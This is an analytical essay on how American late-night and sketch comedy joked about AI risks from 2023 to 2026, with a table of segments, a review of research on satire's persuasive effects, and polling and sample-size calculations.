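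Seven weeks after his editorial on extinction, Maher did another on AI, this time criticizing students. *Bill Maher's New Rule* (2026), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, describes the editorial. Graduates had been booing commencement speakers who praised AI, because they feared it would take their jobs. Maher granted that only about 35 percent of graduates find work in the field they studied, then turned to how little they know of mathematics, history and geography. Weekly comedy needs a new angle each time, and extinction doesn't offer many. By June, Maher, who thought AI more dire than nuclear weapons, was joking about it as a problem of employment and bad schooling.

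### The network hosts

Jimmy Fallon, who hosts *The Tonight Show* on NBC, took up the subject on 14 September 2026, the day Trump called the danger a hoax. The Daily Beast's *Fallon Exposes Problem With Trump’s Bonkers ‘High IQ’ Boast* includes most of his jokes. Trump had written that a smart president was all the control AI needed, and Fallon doubted that Trump could beat Wordle, let alone AI. He said Trump had thought until a week earlier that AI stood for *American Idol*. Fallon never told viewers what the "concerns over AI" were, but he predicted that Trump would deal with them by renaming AI "American intelligence". Fifteen days later, Trump renamed it "super intelligence".

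Jimmy Kimmel covered the name change on ABC that same night. *Jimmy Kimmel Rips Trump’s Push to Rename AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (Ray, 2026) reports his joke that OpenAI must be very excited. The next night he told his audience that some chief executives had asked the government for guardrails "so we don't wind up exterminating human life", and that Trump wanted the companies to police themselves. The Daily Beast's *Kimmel Exposes Trump’s Perfect Metaphor for His Lack of Intelligence* quotes him comparing this to politely asking the Terminator to stop terminating, and to letting children police their own Halloween candy.

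The Terminator joke is slightly muddled because the killer robot stands for the companies rather than their products. The candy joke works better because anyone can see why the person who wants the sweets shouldn't be the one who counts them, and viewers don't have to believe in killer robots to get it. Kimmel then moved to the accord's signature block, which had Trump as president of the "Unites States". A misspelling is much easier to show on screen than the more serious defect mentioned in the same article, which is that none of the accord's four layers of controls involves a government auditor or requires anyone to publish the findings.

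Kimmel had criticized the industry's leaders before. In December 2025, he attacked *Time* for putting the "Architects of AI" on its Person of the Year cover, according to Fox Charleston's *President Donald Trump's AI executive order blocks state regulations*.

Stephen Colbert's *Late Show* ended before the autumn of 2026. Michigan Public's *Stephen Colbert and late night hosts strike again* (2026) gave the date of the last episode as 21 May. His earlier AI material was mostly about money and Trump. One segment, *The A.I. Stock Bubble*, covered how AI companies were trying to raise revenue, including through erotic chatbots, as investors grew nervous. In October 2025 he mocked an AI-generated video that Trump had shared, though the joke was hardly about AI. The video shows a crowned Trump dropping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet, and Mediaite's *Stephen Colbert Offers Dietary Advice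 to ‘King Trump’* quotes Colbert calling it "insane" but accurate.

Colbert also told the historian Yuval Noah Harari that he was ready for machines to run society. Fox News' *Colbert says he is 'ready' for AI* reported this as something he was arguing for. It was more likely a comedian's complaint about the people running society now, but it shows how losing control to AI can sound appealing to people who are unhappy with Congress.

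Seth Meyers joked about deepfakes after ABC suspended Kimmel in September 2025. He pretended to be a loyal Trump supporter and said that any old clips of him mocking the president were "obviously deep fakes". According to TheWrap's *Seth Meyers Sucks Up to Trump After Kimmel Suspension*, he then identified a genuine picture of himself as the teenage Sheldon from a sitcom. *South Park* gave Trump the same excuse two months later. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Meyers's guest Rachel Maddow raised a different danger. Christy (2026), in *Maddow*, a post for the conservative site NewsBusters, summarised her as claiming that Trump was making sure the military would be able to kill us all with AI. That would be a government using AI deliberately rather than losing control of it.

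### Greg Gutfeld and the word "hysteria"

Greg Gutfeld hosts *Gutfeld!*, a conservative comedy show that airs on weeknights on Fox News. Fox News Radio releases his monologues as podcasts with one-line descriptions, and at least five from late August to early December 2026 were about AI. *Embracing A.I.* (2026) covers the argument over data centres. *The A.I. Watchdog Problem* (2026), released three weeks later, is about how "the A.I. hysteria is heating up". Gutfeld then discussed Bill Gates's comment that AI is powerful enough to cause a billion deaths in *Bill Gates & his A.I. apocalypse* (2026), and people's many concerns about AI in *Why AI Researchers Started Smoking* (2026). In December, he discussed a non-profit that works on "sentience engineering" in *A.I. And The Introduction Of Sentience Engineering* (2026).

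Gutfeld therefore came back to AI that autumn about as often as Stewart did, though he made many more episodes. The word "hysteria" suggests he belittled the claim, and it appeared four days after Trump's "hoax" posts. But someone else at Fox probably wrote the descriptions, and the titles don't all suggest the same attitude. The one about smoking sounds like a joke that accepts the claim, because a researcher who expects the world to end soon has no reason to avoid smoking.

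A year earlier he had sounded more worried. Fox News Radio's *Vaccinating A.I.* (2025) lists his concerns as people using AI for scams and a new method of "vaccinating" it. The second probably referred to research Anthropic had published that month, in which the company deliberately pushed a model towards bad traits during training so that it would be less likely to pick them up from its data. That is a strange topic for a comedy monologue, and closer to the alignment problem than most of what the other hosts covered. He advised anyone afraid of being replaced to be creative.

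### Twenty pieces, 2023 to 2026

The table lists 20 segments, monologues, sketches and episodes that American television comedy shows released between January 2023 and early December 2026. To qualify, a piece had to have AI or the companies behind it as its main subject for longer than a single joke, and a published account had to describe the jokes well enough to show whom they mock. The table excludes interviews. Where a show joked about the same news event on several nights, the table includes only the fullest piece. *The Daily Show* therefore has one row for the White House accord, although *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs* (Welch, 2026) describes an earlier edition that also mocked it.

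The last column uses the four treatments of a claim: stating it, accepting it, belittling it, or belittling the person who makes it.

| Date | Show | Main harm | Main target | Extinction argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 Feb 2023 | *Last Week Tonight* | Bias | Companies with opaque software | States it |
| 8 Mar 2023 | *South Park*, "Deep Learning" | Cheating | Pupils and their teacher | None |
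| 27 Oct 2023 | *South Park*, "Joining the Panderverse" | Jobs | Graduates | None |
| 1 Apr 2024 | *The Daily Show* (Stewart) | Jobs | AI executives | None |
| June 2025 | *The Daily Show* (Lewis Black) | Cheating | Students and professors | None |
| 22 June 2025 | *Last Week Tonight* | Slop | People who profit from slop | None |
| 20 Aug 2025 | *South Park*, "Sickofancy" | Sycophancy | A user who believes the praise | None |
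| 12 Nov 2025 | *South Park*, "Sora Not Sorry" | Deepfakes | Children, Peter Thiel and Sora | None |
| Nov 2025 | *Saturday Night Live* (family photographs) | Deepfakes | A photo app | None |
| 17 Apr 2026 | *Real Time* | Extinction | AI executives | Accepts it |
| 26 Apr 2026 | *Last Week Tonight* | Sycophancy | Chatbot companies | None |
| 5 June 2026 | *Real Time* | Jobs | Students | None |
| 14 Sept 2026 | *The Tonight Show* | Loss of control | Trump | None |
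| 21 Sept 2026 | *The Daily Show* (Stewart) | Extinction | Trump and his allies | States it |
| 26 Sept 2026 | *Saturday Night Live* (Amodei) | Extinction | Dario Amodei | Belittles the person |
| 30 Sept 2026 | *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* | Extinction | Trump | States it |
| 30 Sept 2026 | *South Park*, "Billionaire Weenietown" | Electricity | Billionaires | None |
| 5 Oct 2026 | *The Daily Show* (Stewart) | Extinction | Trump | Accepts it |
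| 25 Nov 2026 | *South Park*, "City Endings" | Electricity | Billionaires and the mayor | None |
| 30 Nov 2026 | *The Daily Show* (Stewart) | Corporate power | Nvidia and its defenders | None |

Extinction is the main harm in five pieces and lost jobs in three. Cheating, sycophancy, deepfakes and electricity are each the main harm in two, and bias, slop, corporate power and loss of control in one each. Ten pieces target companies and the people who own or run them, five target ordinary users and workers, and four target Trump. "Sora Not Sorry" blames too many groups to be sorted this way.

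Fourteen of the 20 pieces in the table don't address the extinction argument. Of the other six, three state it, two accept it and one belittles the person making it. After Oliver's two sentences in February 2023, no piece mentions it until Maher's editorial in April 2026. The remaining four fall in the fifteen days from 21 September to 5 October 2026.

None of the 20 pieces belittles the claim itself, but the table may have missed some that do. Such jokes are most likely to be found on *Gutfeld!*, which has no row because Fox's one-line descriptions don't record the jokes. The entertainment sites that write up late-night monologues also favor jokes about Trump, so the table probably has too many of those and too few jokes from conservatives. A few rows could also be classified differently. Fallon's joke about Wordle treats AI as an opponent somebody has to beat, which comes close to accepting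 the claim, and Oliver's wording in 2023 leaned towards belittling it. With only 20 pieces, moving two or three rows would change the counts noticeably, but it wouldn't remove the three-year gap.

### Off the air in May 2023

Part of that gap is due to a strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters. The strike began on 2 May 2023, and late-night shows with Guild writers stopped production the same day. The Daily Beast's *Greg Gutfeld’s ‘Late-Night Comedy Show’ Unaffected by Writers Strike* reported that *Gutfeld!* would carry on because its writers weren't in the union.

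Two weeks into the strike, on 16 May, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. In the best-known passage, which WNYC Studios carried on the radio programme *On the Media*, he said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and that he wanted to work with the government to prevent that. Will Oremus of *The Washington Post* then told listeners to be wary of the idea that the man building the leading AI systems is also the one to save us from them. Three years later, Jane Wickline got laughs from much the same idea when she played Amodei. The 22-word statement on extinction came out on 30 May, two weeks after the hearing.

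A clip of a chief executive asking senators to restrain him would have suited a late-night monologue, but the writers' strike had stopped the shows. It ended on 27 September. *Real Time* came back two days later, *Last Week Tonight* on 1 October, and Colbert, Kimmel, Fallon and Meyers on 2 October. *Saturday Night Live* followed on 14 October and *The Daily Show* on 16 October. By 2 October the hearing was four and a half months old, the House of Representatives was about to remove its Speaker, and war in Gaza was less than a week away.

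The strike explains why these hosts missed the first big wave of warnings, but it can't explain their coverage over the next two and a half years. All the shows were back by November 2023, when Britain held an international summit on AI's most serious risks, and OpenAI's board fired Altman two weeks later.

The writers were striking partly over AI themselves. When talks broke down, the studios had rejected the union's proposals on AI and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. The final agreement gave the writers a good deal more:

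- AI can't be the writer of a script, and what it produces doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't hand someone a machine's draft and pay the lower fee for an adaptation.
- A company can't require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to, if the company agrees.
- A company has to tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.
- The union kept the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is forbidden, but the two sides didn't settle the question.

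### Why these harms and not others

The threat to writers' own jobs may help explain which harms comedians chose. By 2023 Joe Toplyn, a former late-night writer, had patented Witscript, a program that used an OpenAI model to turn headlines into monologue jokes. The Daily Beast asked whether such a program could replace Jimmy Fallon. Hosts have a stake as well. *The Latest AI Slop Trend?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) reported in October 2026 that people were making AI videos in which Fallon and Conan O'Brien leer at invented influencers.

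Two of the three pieces about jobs came out within about six months of the strike, but neither is about writers. *South Park*'s is about office workers who can't mend an oven, and Stewart's is about employees in general. Comedians may have thought that viewers would have little sympathy for television comedy writers. The panel on *Gutfeld!*, which had no union writers to offend, welcomed the change, saying at the end of 2023 that "thanks to AI, we're not even going to need actors", according to TheWrap. The theory about jobs predicts this, but the panel's stated reason was that actors such as Mark Ruffalo lecture people about politics, so the remark could just as well be a joke about liberals.

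Viewers' own experience better explains the early choices. All nine pieces before April 2026 are about something a viewer could have encountered by then: a job application, a school essay, a flattering chatbot, or a fake video. Lewis Black's piece on cheating needs no explanation. TheWrap's *Lewis Black Jokes AI Makes All College Kids Lazy* quotes him asking professors whom they will leave their wives for if AI replaces their teaching assistants. Viewers' experience doesn't explain the jump in September 2026, though, because they still hadn't encountered a superintelligence.

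The availability of clips affected comedians' choice of harms less than one might expect. *South Park* and *Saturday Night Live* can make up their material, so a shortage of footage shouldn't hold them back, yet only one of their eight pieces deals with the extinction argument, compared with five of the other twelve. Hosts who covered the argument used footage of people talking about a catastrophe, which had been plentiful since 2023.

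Having somebody recognisable to blame seems a better explanation. All five pieces on extinction target famous men, and three mainly target Trump. This fits what late-night comedy has long done. S. Robert Lichter and two colleagues counted roughly 100,000 jokes for *Politics Is a Joke!* (2014) and found that hosts mostly mock presidents and candidates, usually for their personal failings rather than their policies. Trump's "hoax" posts turned a dispute about machine learning into a story about Trump, which late-night hosts already knew how to tell. Still, Altman and Musk were already famous and warning about AI in 2023, so having a culprit wasn't enough on its own.

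The other half of the answer is probably the news. Maher had Mythos to talk about, and the hosts in September had Coxon's resignation, the hoax posts and the accord, one after another. Topical comedians rarely bring up a subject that isn't already in the headlines. They need an event from that week and a person to connect it to, and no extinction story gave them both while their shows were on the air until 2026.

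In September 2026, experts were no closer than in 2023 to agreeing on how AI would kill everyone. This didn't stop comedians from joking about it, but it seems to have affected the content of their jokes. A comedian can mock cheating by showing a pupil copying an essay, but there is no such scene for extinction, so Kimmel borrowed the Terminator, Stewart used killer robots and a mascot with a gangster's voice, and Wickline used the devil. Of the four, only Maher, who used hacking and war games, took his images from things AI systems had actually done.

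### What hardly anybody joked about

Bias appears only in the first row of the table. Companies kept using software to sort job applicants after 2023, and Oliver's passage on it was one of the strongest in any of these pieces, but the other comedians didn't cover it. Perhaps he had already used the best joke on the subject, the one about Jared.

The near absence of fraud is more surprising. Gutfeld mentioned scams in 2025, but no piece in the table is mainly about them. Yet criminals commonly use AI to copy a grandchild's voice and ask for bail money, and this scam has a clear villain and some comic potential. Sexual deepfakes of real women and girls get little more than a mention from Oliver and a cartoon version in "Sora Not Sorry", probably because a joke about them can easily humiliate the victim again.

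Several of the dangers that could kill the most people are missing too. Maddow raised military AI while appearing as a guest, but no host built a piece around it. No one in the table discussed the possibility that AI could help a small group make a biological weapon, although that scenario, unlike extinction, comes with a fairly clear account of who would do what. It requires only a person with bad intentions and a helpful chatbot, not a runaway machine.

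Comedians have also mostly ignored the possibility of losing control to AI gradually, without any single disaster. Companies and governments would hand decisions over to software one after another because it makes them faster or better than people do, until nobody could take them back. Stewart's mascot came closest to portraying this, but then it started making threats.

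## What satire does to an audience

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people watched jokes about AI killing everyone and then reported what they believed. Evidence about the effects of such jokes comes mostly from studies of satire about climate change and American politics, and from a few recent studies of serious warnings about AI.

The closest thing to a direct test used cartoons about self-driving cars, shown in Twitter/X posts by an invented scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon. According to JCOM, which published the research by Alexandra Frank and her colleagues, some of the cartoons were mildly satirical, some had animals or objects behaving like people, and some did both. People who found them funny tended to like Devon more. Duncombe (2025), in *Humor helps convey science, study suggests*, notes that the humour was lighthearted and the scientist unknown. The researchers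 wanted to know how joking affects a scientist's image, so their results don't show whether a joke can make anyone more or less afraid of AI.

In principle, a joke could affect a viewer's opinion of AI by drawing attention to a subject they would otherwise skip, teaching them some facts about it, or keeping them too busy or entertained to argue back. But the viewer might also dismiss its argument as only a joke (message discounting), or take an ambiguous joke as support for what they already thought.

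### Noticing and learning

John Oliver's reputation for teaching people things owes a lot to his 2014 segment on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Quartz's *Fox News viewers are the least informed about net neutrality* reported a University of Delaware survey in which 74 percent of his viewers knew of a proposal to let providers charge websites for faster access to customers, compared with 52 percent of Fox News viewers. But people who already follow such debates may be the ones who choose to watch Oliver, so the gap doesn't show how much he taught them.

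Becker and Bode (2018) ran an experiment with 296 people, comparing John Oliver's coverage of net neutrality with ABC News's. Participants learned as much from Oliver as from the news, but the news made the issue seem more important. That is a serious drawback for satire that warns about extinction, because learning that some researchers think AI could kill everyone is easier than deciding whether this deserves more attention than an issue such as health insurance.

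*How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) pooled 70 studies with 22,969 participants. People learned more from satirical news than from a message with no relevant information, but no more than from ordinary news with the same content. So if satire has an advantage in teaching facts, it is that it reaches people who wouldn't have watched the news. It also has to contain some facts, and Jon Stewart's monologue of 5 October 2026 contained far fewer facts about AI than the interview with Jacob Coxon that followed it.

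### Arguing back less

To get a joke, a listener has to notice that something doesn't fit and find the idea that makes it fit. The communication researcher Dannagal Young proposed in 2008 that this could make listeners less likely to challenge the joke's argument. They may have less attention left for finding faults in it, or they may be enjoying themselves and not want to. In Young's experiment, people examined the arguments in late-night jokes less critically than they examined serious versions.

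The type of joke may matter too. In a later experiment, 188 people watched clips of Stewart attacking American policy in Iraq with either sarcasm, which is easy to decode, or irony, which takes more work. They questioned the premises of the ironic clips less. Stewart used both in the autumn of 2026. His praise for the "seriously high-IQ people" who would police AI was plain sarcasm. His tower of technology executives was closer to irony, because he pretended to accept what Nvidia's defenders had said and let the audience work out what was wrong with it.

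If laughing makes people less critical, it helps bad arguments as much as good ones. It would help a host who argues that AI is nothing to fear because a gadget can't find the wifi. It would also have helped Trump's line about robots marching into American cities, at least among people who found it funny.

### Only a joke

Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne found in 2007 that a joke can lower people's resistance to a message while also giving them a reason to dismiss it. In their first study, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by Bill Maher. Those who found the monologue funnier liked Maher more, followed it more closely and argued against it less, but were also more inclined to dismiss it as a joke. These were only correlations, so the researchers ran an experiment with 204 other students, varying how funny a message based on Chris Rock's comedy was and whether they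 named Rock as its source. The students thought about the funny versions about as deeply as the serious ones, but discounted them more and were no more persuaded by them immediately afterwards.

A week later, the comic version had gained influence. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect and usually explain it by saying that people remember an argument longer than their reason for dismissing it. If the same happens with satire about AI, a viewer might laugh off Maher's editorial on Friday and find the 20 percent chance of extinction more troubling by the following weekend. However, the evidence comes from one group of students who read a transcript, and most later experiments on satire measured its effects only right after the clip or article ended.

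Maher considered doing his April 2026 editorial without jokes, perhaps because he worried that viewers would discount what he said. Burgers and Brugman's pooled results show that people do discount satirical news more than regular news, but also enjoy it more. A serious version might therefore have persuaded a larger share of its viewers but attracted fewer of them.

*The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (Droog and Burgers, 2024) reports six experiments with 3,139 participants. Humour made people less angry, and less angry people agreed more with the message. But humour also led people to discount the message and worry less, both of which reduced agreement. These effects roughly cancelled out, so humour made no overall difference to people's attitudes.

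The result about worry is probably the most relevant one for AI. Someone who warns about extinction wants the audience to worry, but a comedian who jokes about the danger may relieve that worry while explaining it. One critic found it "soothing" to watch Jane Wickline's frantic portrayal of Dario Amodei. A viewer could come away from such a sketch knowing more about the warning but feeling calmer about it, so researchers would need to measure both knowledge and worry.

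### What conservatives saw in Colbert

Before hosting *The Late Show*, Stephen Colbert spent nine years on Comedy Central playing a pompous conservative commentator, and he almost never broke character. *The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) showed 332 undergraduates a three-minute clip in which this character interviews the left-wing journalist Amy Goodman about the Iraq war and tells her that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong.

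The more conservative students were, the more likely they were to think that Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about liberals. Liberal students were more likely to think he was being satirical. Both groups found him about equally funny, so the conservatives recognized the comedy but thought Goodman was its target.

Ideology had a real but modest effect. After allowing for sex, race, age, income, party and how often the students watched the show, it accounted for about another 6 percent of the differences in how they read the clip. Students who watched the show more often were less likely to think Colbert meant what he said. The study is good evidence of how students interpreted the clip, but because they all saw it and there was no comparison group, it is poor evidence that the clip changed their views. LaMarre and colleagues found that students who thought Colbert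 approved of embedding reporters with troops tended to approve of it themselves. The researchers suggest that his supposed opinion had influenced the students, but the students may have assumed that a man they liked agreed with them.

Stewart is harder to misread because he steps out of the joke, comments on it and laughs at himself. Oliver also tells his audience what he thinks. Wickline had no chance to do this when she played Amodei, because sketch performers normally stay in character until the end, and reviewers disagreed about what her sketch meant.

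Political ideology may not predict how viewers read such a sketch as well as it did with Colbert, since Trump and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, disagreed about the danger. A viewer's existing opinion of AI companies might matter more. Someone who already thinks Anthropic exaggerates would see a fraud contradicting himself, while someone afraid of AI would see a man who has accidentally told the truth.

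A sketch can also change what viewers think of the person it mocks. Derek Rucker, who studies persuasion at Northwestern University, warns in Kellogg Insight's *Does satire soften the blow of criticism?* that mocking people can make them seem less than human. Burgers and Brugman found only limited evidence that satire persuades overall, but the effect was stronger when satire targeted people or groups, and stronger on television than online or in print. American late-night comedy meets both conditions. But if a sketch mocking Amodei changes a viewer's mind, it most likely changes their opinion of Amodei rather than of AI.

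Their analysis also found that satire was more persuasive with students than with the general population. Much of this research uses students, so a typical published result probably overstates the effect on people watching at home. Satire was also more persuasive with Republicans than with other voters, which is surprising given how many of these comedians are liberals. Liberal viewers may already agree with the host, which leaves less opinion to change.

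The result can also depend on what researchers compare the satire with. In *More engagement equals more persuasion?* (2025), people who read a satirical article about a company distrusted the company more than people who read a regular article on the same subject, but no more than people who read an unrelated article. So the satire may have had no effect, and the regular article may have made readers trust the company a little more. A test of a sketch about Anthropic will need two comparison groups, one that watches the news and one that watches something unrelated.

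### Ninety-seven scientists in lab coats

The best evidence that Oliver can change what people believe comes from a four-and-a-half-minute segment that aired in May 2014. He complained that television debates about climate change put one scientist against one sceptic, as if opinion were evenly split. He then held what he called a statistically representative debate, in which 97 scientists drowned out three sceptics.

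Brewer and McKnight (2017), in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate*, tested Oliver's climate segment on 288 people with a median age of 21, recruited by students on a university course. About half watched it, and the rest watched his segment on net neutrality. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that the earth is warming because of human activity and what they thought most scientists believe.

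| | Watched net neutrality | Watched climate | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own belief in global warming | 5.64 | 5.97 | 0.24 |
| Belief that most scientists accept it | 5.63 | 6.21 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The climate segment had the largest effect on people who were least interested in the subject. Among them, the estimated rating of what scientists believe was 5.87 for those who had watched the segment and 4.48 for those who hadn't. Among the most interested, the two figures were almost the same. Political party made no detectable difference.

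The result for viewers' own beliefs is less certain than it looks. Brewer and McKnight excluded 15 people who had watched the climate segment but couldn't correctly say what Oliver thought. They had no matching test for the other group, so they removed inattentive or resistant people from only one group. Those 15 believed less in global warming than the segment's other viewers, so excluding them raised that group's average. When they were included, the groups no longer differed significantly in their own beliefs, but they still differed significantly in what they thought scientists believe. Oliver probably taught viewers about the scientific consensus, and he may have changed their own beliefs a little.

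The same researchers got a similar result in an earlier experiment, which they described in a National Geographic article, *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire*. People who saw Stewart affirm global warming on *The Daily Show* became more certain of it. Colbert's clip also made viewers more certain, even though some thought he was a real sceptic.

A comedian can't simply copy the stunt for AI, because AI experts have no 97 percent consensus. A representative debate would have hundreds of experts shouting different estimates of the risk. It might be funny, and viewers would learn that the risk is in dispute, which is true but less alarming than a consensus would be.

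Satire could have a more modest effect by correcting viewers' beliefs about how many people in the AI industry have warned about extinction. Even Stewart greatly underestimated the number when he interviewed Coxon, and many of his viewers probably did too. The climate experiment suggests that this kind of mistake is the easiest to correct.

### Serious warnings about AI

People can change their minds about AI in a single sitting, at least when the material isn't meant to be funny. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans collected between January and May 2026. Most participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got versions that described the software in human terms, such as by saying that models "think", and half got versions that avoided this. The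 wording made little or no difference to their views.

Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially across questions about whether people might lose control of AI, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

Unlike a television audience, these readers were paid, had to pass a reading test, and answered the second set of questions straight after finishing. Someone half-watching a sketch at midnight takes in much less. The result about wording is only slightly reassuring for comedians, whom critics might accuse of misleading people by giving AI a face and a voice, because Hou and colleagues compared phrases like "how they think" with drier ones, a much milder contrast than turning a chatbot into a gangster.

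A live audience changed its views even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. They had chosen to attend, so their initial estimate was far above the general public's.

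Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. This matches a weaker result in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where AI experts who read articles on safety became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance.

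Newcomers also learned the most from Oliver's scientists, so a comedian whose audience came for the jokes may be talking to the people who are easiest to influence. That influence won't necessarily make them more worried. The Harvard newcomers heard the case for alarm at length and had no experience of the subject to weigh against it. People who knew equally little might have become less worried if they had first heard a good joke about hysterical programmers.

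### Comets, ice and missiles

Satire about other catastrophes is an obvious source of evidence, and the best-known recent example is Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (2021). Two astronomers discover that a comet will destroy the earth, and politicians, television hosts and a technology billionaire all find reasons not to deal with it. McKay meant the comet to represent climate change. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark used it to represent AI in an essay for *Time*. The allegory is useful to campaigners because it fits both dangers so easily, but it isn't evidence that either danger is real, since McKay wrote the story so that the astronomers are right.

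Researchers learned more from two catastrophe films that weren't comedies. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans about *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which climate change freezes New York, when it came out in 2004. People who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't. But only about one adult in ten had seen it, and national opinion hardly changed.

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on a single night, but surveys from just before and just after the broadcast found little change in views on nuclear policy. Most viewers presumably opposed nuclear war already. A comedian who warns about AI could have the same difficulty, because before any comedian seriously tried to persuade Americans, many had already told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity.

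### The polls since 2023

In January 2023, a month before Oliver's first main segment on AI, a Monmouth University poll found that 55 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 percent in 2015. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, and in mid-2025 it found that 43 percent were. The two pollsters used different wording and methods, so the lower April figure doesn't show that worry fell after January. YouGov's figures suggest that fear of extinction stayed fairly level during the three years in which comedians mostly ignored it.

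These answers don't show that people knew the argument. Someone who remembers *The Terminator* can tell a pollster they are somewhat worried without having heard of the alignment problem. The idea that AI might end humanity was familiar before ChatGPT, but the reasons for it may not have been, and standard polls don't measure whether people know them.

The Pew Research Center has a longer series of surveys on a vaguer question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

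| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Nearly all the change in concern came in the first half of 2023. Oliver's segment and *South Park*'s "Deep Learning" came out in that period, but so did GPT-4, the open letter asking for a pause, the 22-word statement and Sam Altman's Senate testimony, so the timing doesn't show that comedy caused the change. The writers' strike also kept most late-night comedy off the air for part of that period. Concern then stayed level from 2023 to 2025, while comedians returned to work and made fun of executives, slop and flattering chatbots. This suggests that their jokes had little effect on general concern, but the evidence is weak because something else, such as people finding chatbots useful, could have offset their effect.

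The effect of satire is even harder to isolate in the autumn of 2026. September's Reuters/Ipsos poll ended the day before Stewart's first monologue about extinction and six days before Wickline's portrayal of Amodei, so neither can have influenced it. If a pollster had repeated the questions in October, the answers would have reflected both pieces, along with the CBS report, the White House accord, hundreds of news stories and conversations about Coxon. The timing of any rise in concern would not show whether the comedy or the news had caused it.

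### What one clip would have to do

Even without any news, one comedy clip would be very hard to detect in a national poll. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether they worry that AI could wipe out humanity, and half say yes. A late-night show then broadcasts a clip, and the pollster asks a different 1,000 adults. If nobody in the country has changed their mind, the two results will still differ by up to 4.4 percentage points in 95 out of 100 such pairs, simply because of who happened to answer:

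1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

So the clip would have to move national opinion by about 4.4 points to stand out. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, which makes that about 12 million people. The change in the poll is:

share of adults who watched × net share of those viewers who changed their answer

The net change in worry is the number of viewers who became worried minus the number who stopped worrying. If a clip makes a million people worried and reassures a million who already were, the poll result stays the same even though two million people changed their minds.

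The effect of 0.24 that Brewer and McKnight found for viewers' own beliefs is a reasonable starting point for the second number. If opinions follow a bell curve and 50 percent of viewers are worried at the start, an effect of that size raises the share to about 59.5 percent, a net change of 9.5 points. This estimate is generous because it comes from a young audience measured immediately and leaves out the 15 people who missed Oliver's point. The audience sizes in the table are invented and count people who watched on television or online.

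| Adults who watch | Share of all adults | Change in the national poll | Net change among viewers needed to reach 4.4 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 million | 1.1% | 0.1 points | Impossible |
| 10 million | 3.7% | 0.35 points | Impossible |
| 30 million | 11% | 1.1 points | 40 points |
| 100 million | 37% | 3.5 points | 12 points |

A *Saturday Night Live* sketch with 10 million viewers would not reach the threshold even if it changed every viewer's answer. With 30 million viewers, it would need to change the answers of a net 40 in every 100, a much bigger effect than Oliver's segment with 97 scientists had. At the assumed effect of 9.5 points, about 125 million adults would have to watch.

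With 5,000 people in each round, roughly the size of Pew's 2025 survey, the threshold falls to about 2 points and the necessary audience to about 57 million. Both thresholds are too low, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds uncertainty. A poll would also miss a true change exactly at the threshold about half the time.

Comedy as a whole is more likely than any single clip to shift national opinion measurably. In a national telephone survey in November 2015, 216 of 901 people, or 24 percent, counted as viewers of *Last Week Tonight*, a much larger share than watched any single broadcast. If all such viewers changed their opinions as much as the people in the climate experiment did, national opinion would shift by about 2.3 points, which a very large poll would have some chance of detecting. For that to happen, Oliver would have to make the argument on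 the show, and the effect would have to last for months.

Asking the same people twice would be a better method. Dutch researchers did this around an election. They surveyed a panel of voters before and after a satirical programme attacked the populist politician Geert Wilders, and compared those who had watched it with those who hadn't. A similar panel for AI would need to ask people how worried they were about AI before a new season of comedy began, and later which clips they had seen. It would also need to record what else they had watched and read, because people who watch an interview with Coxon have probably also read about his resignation.
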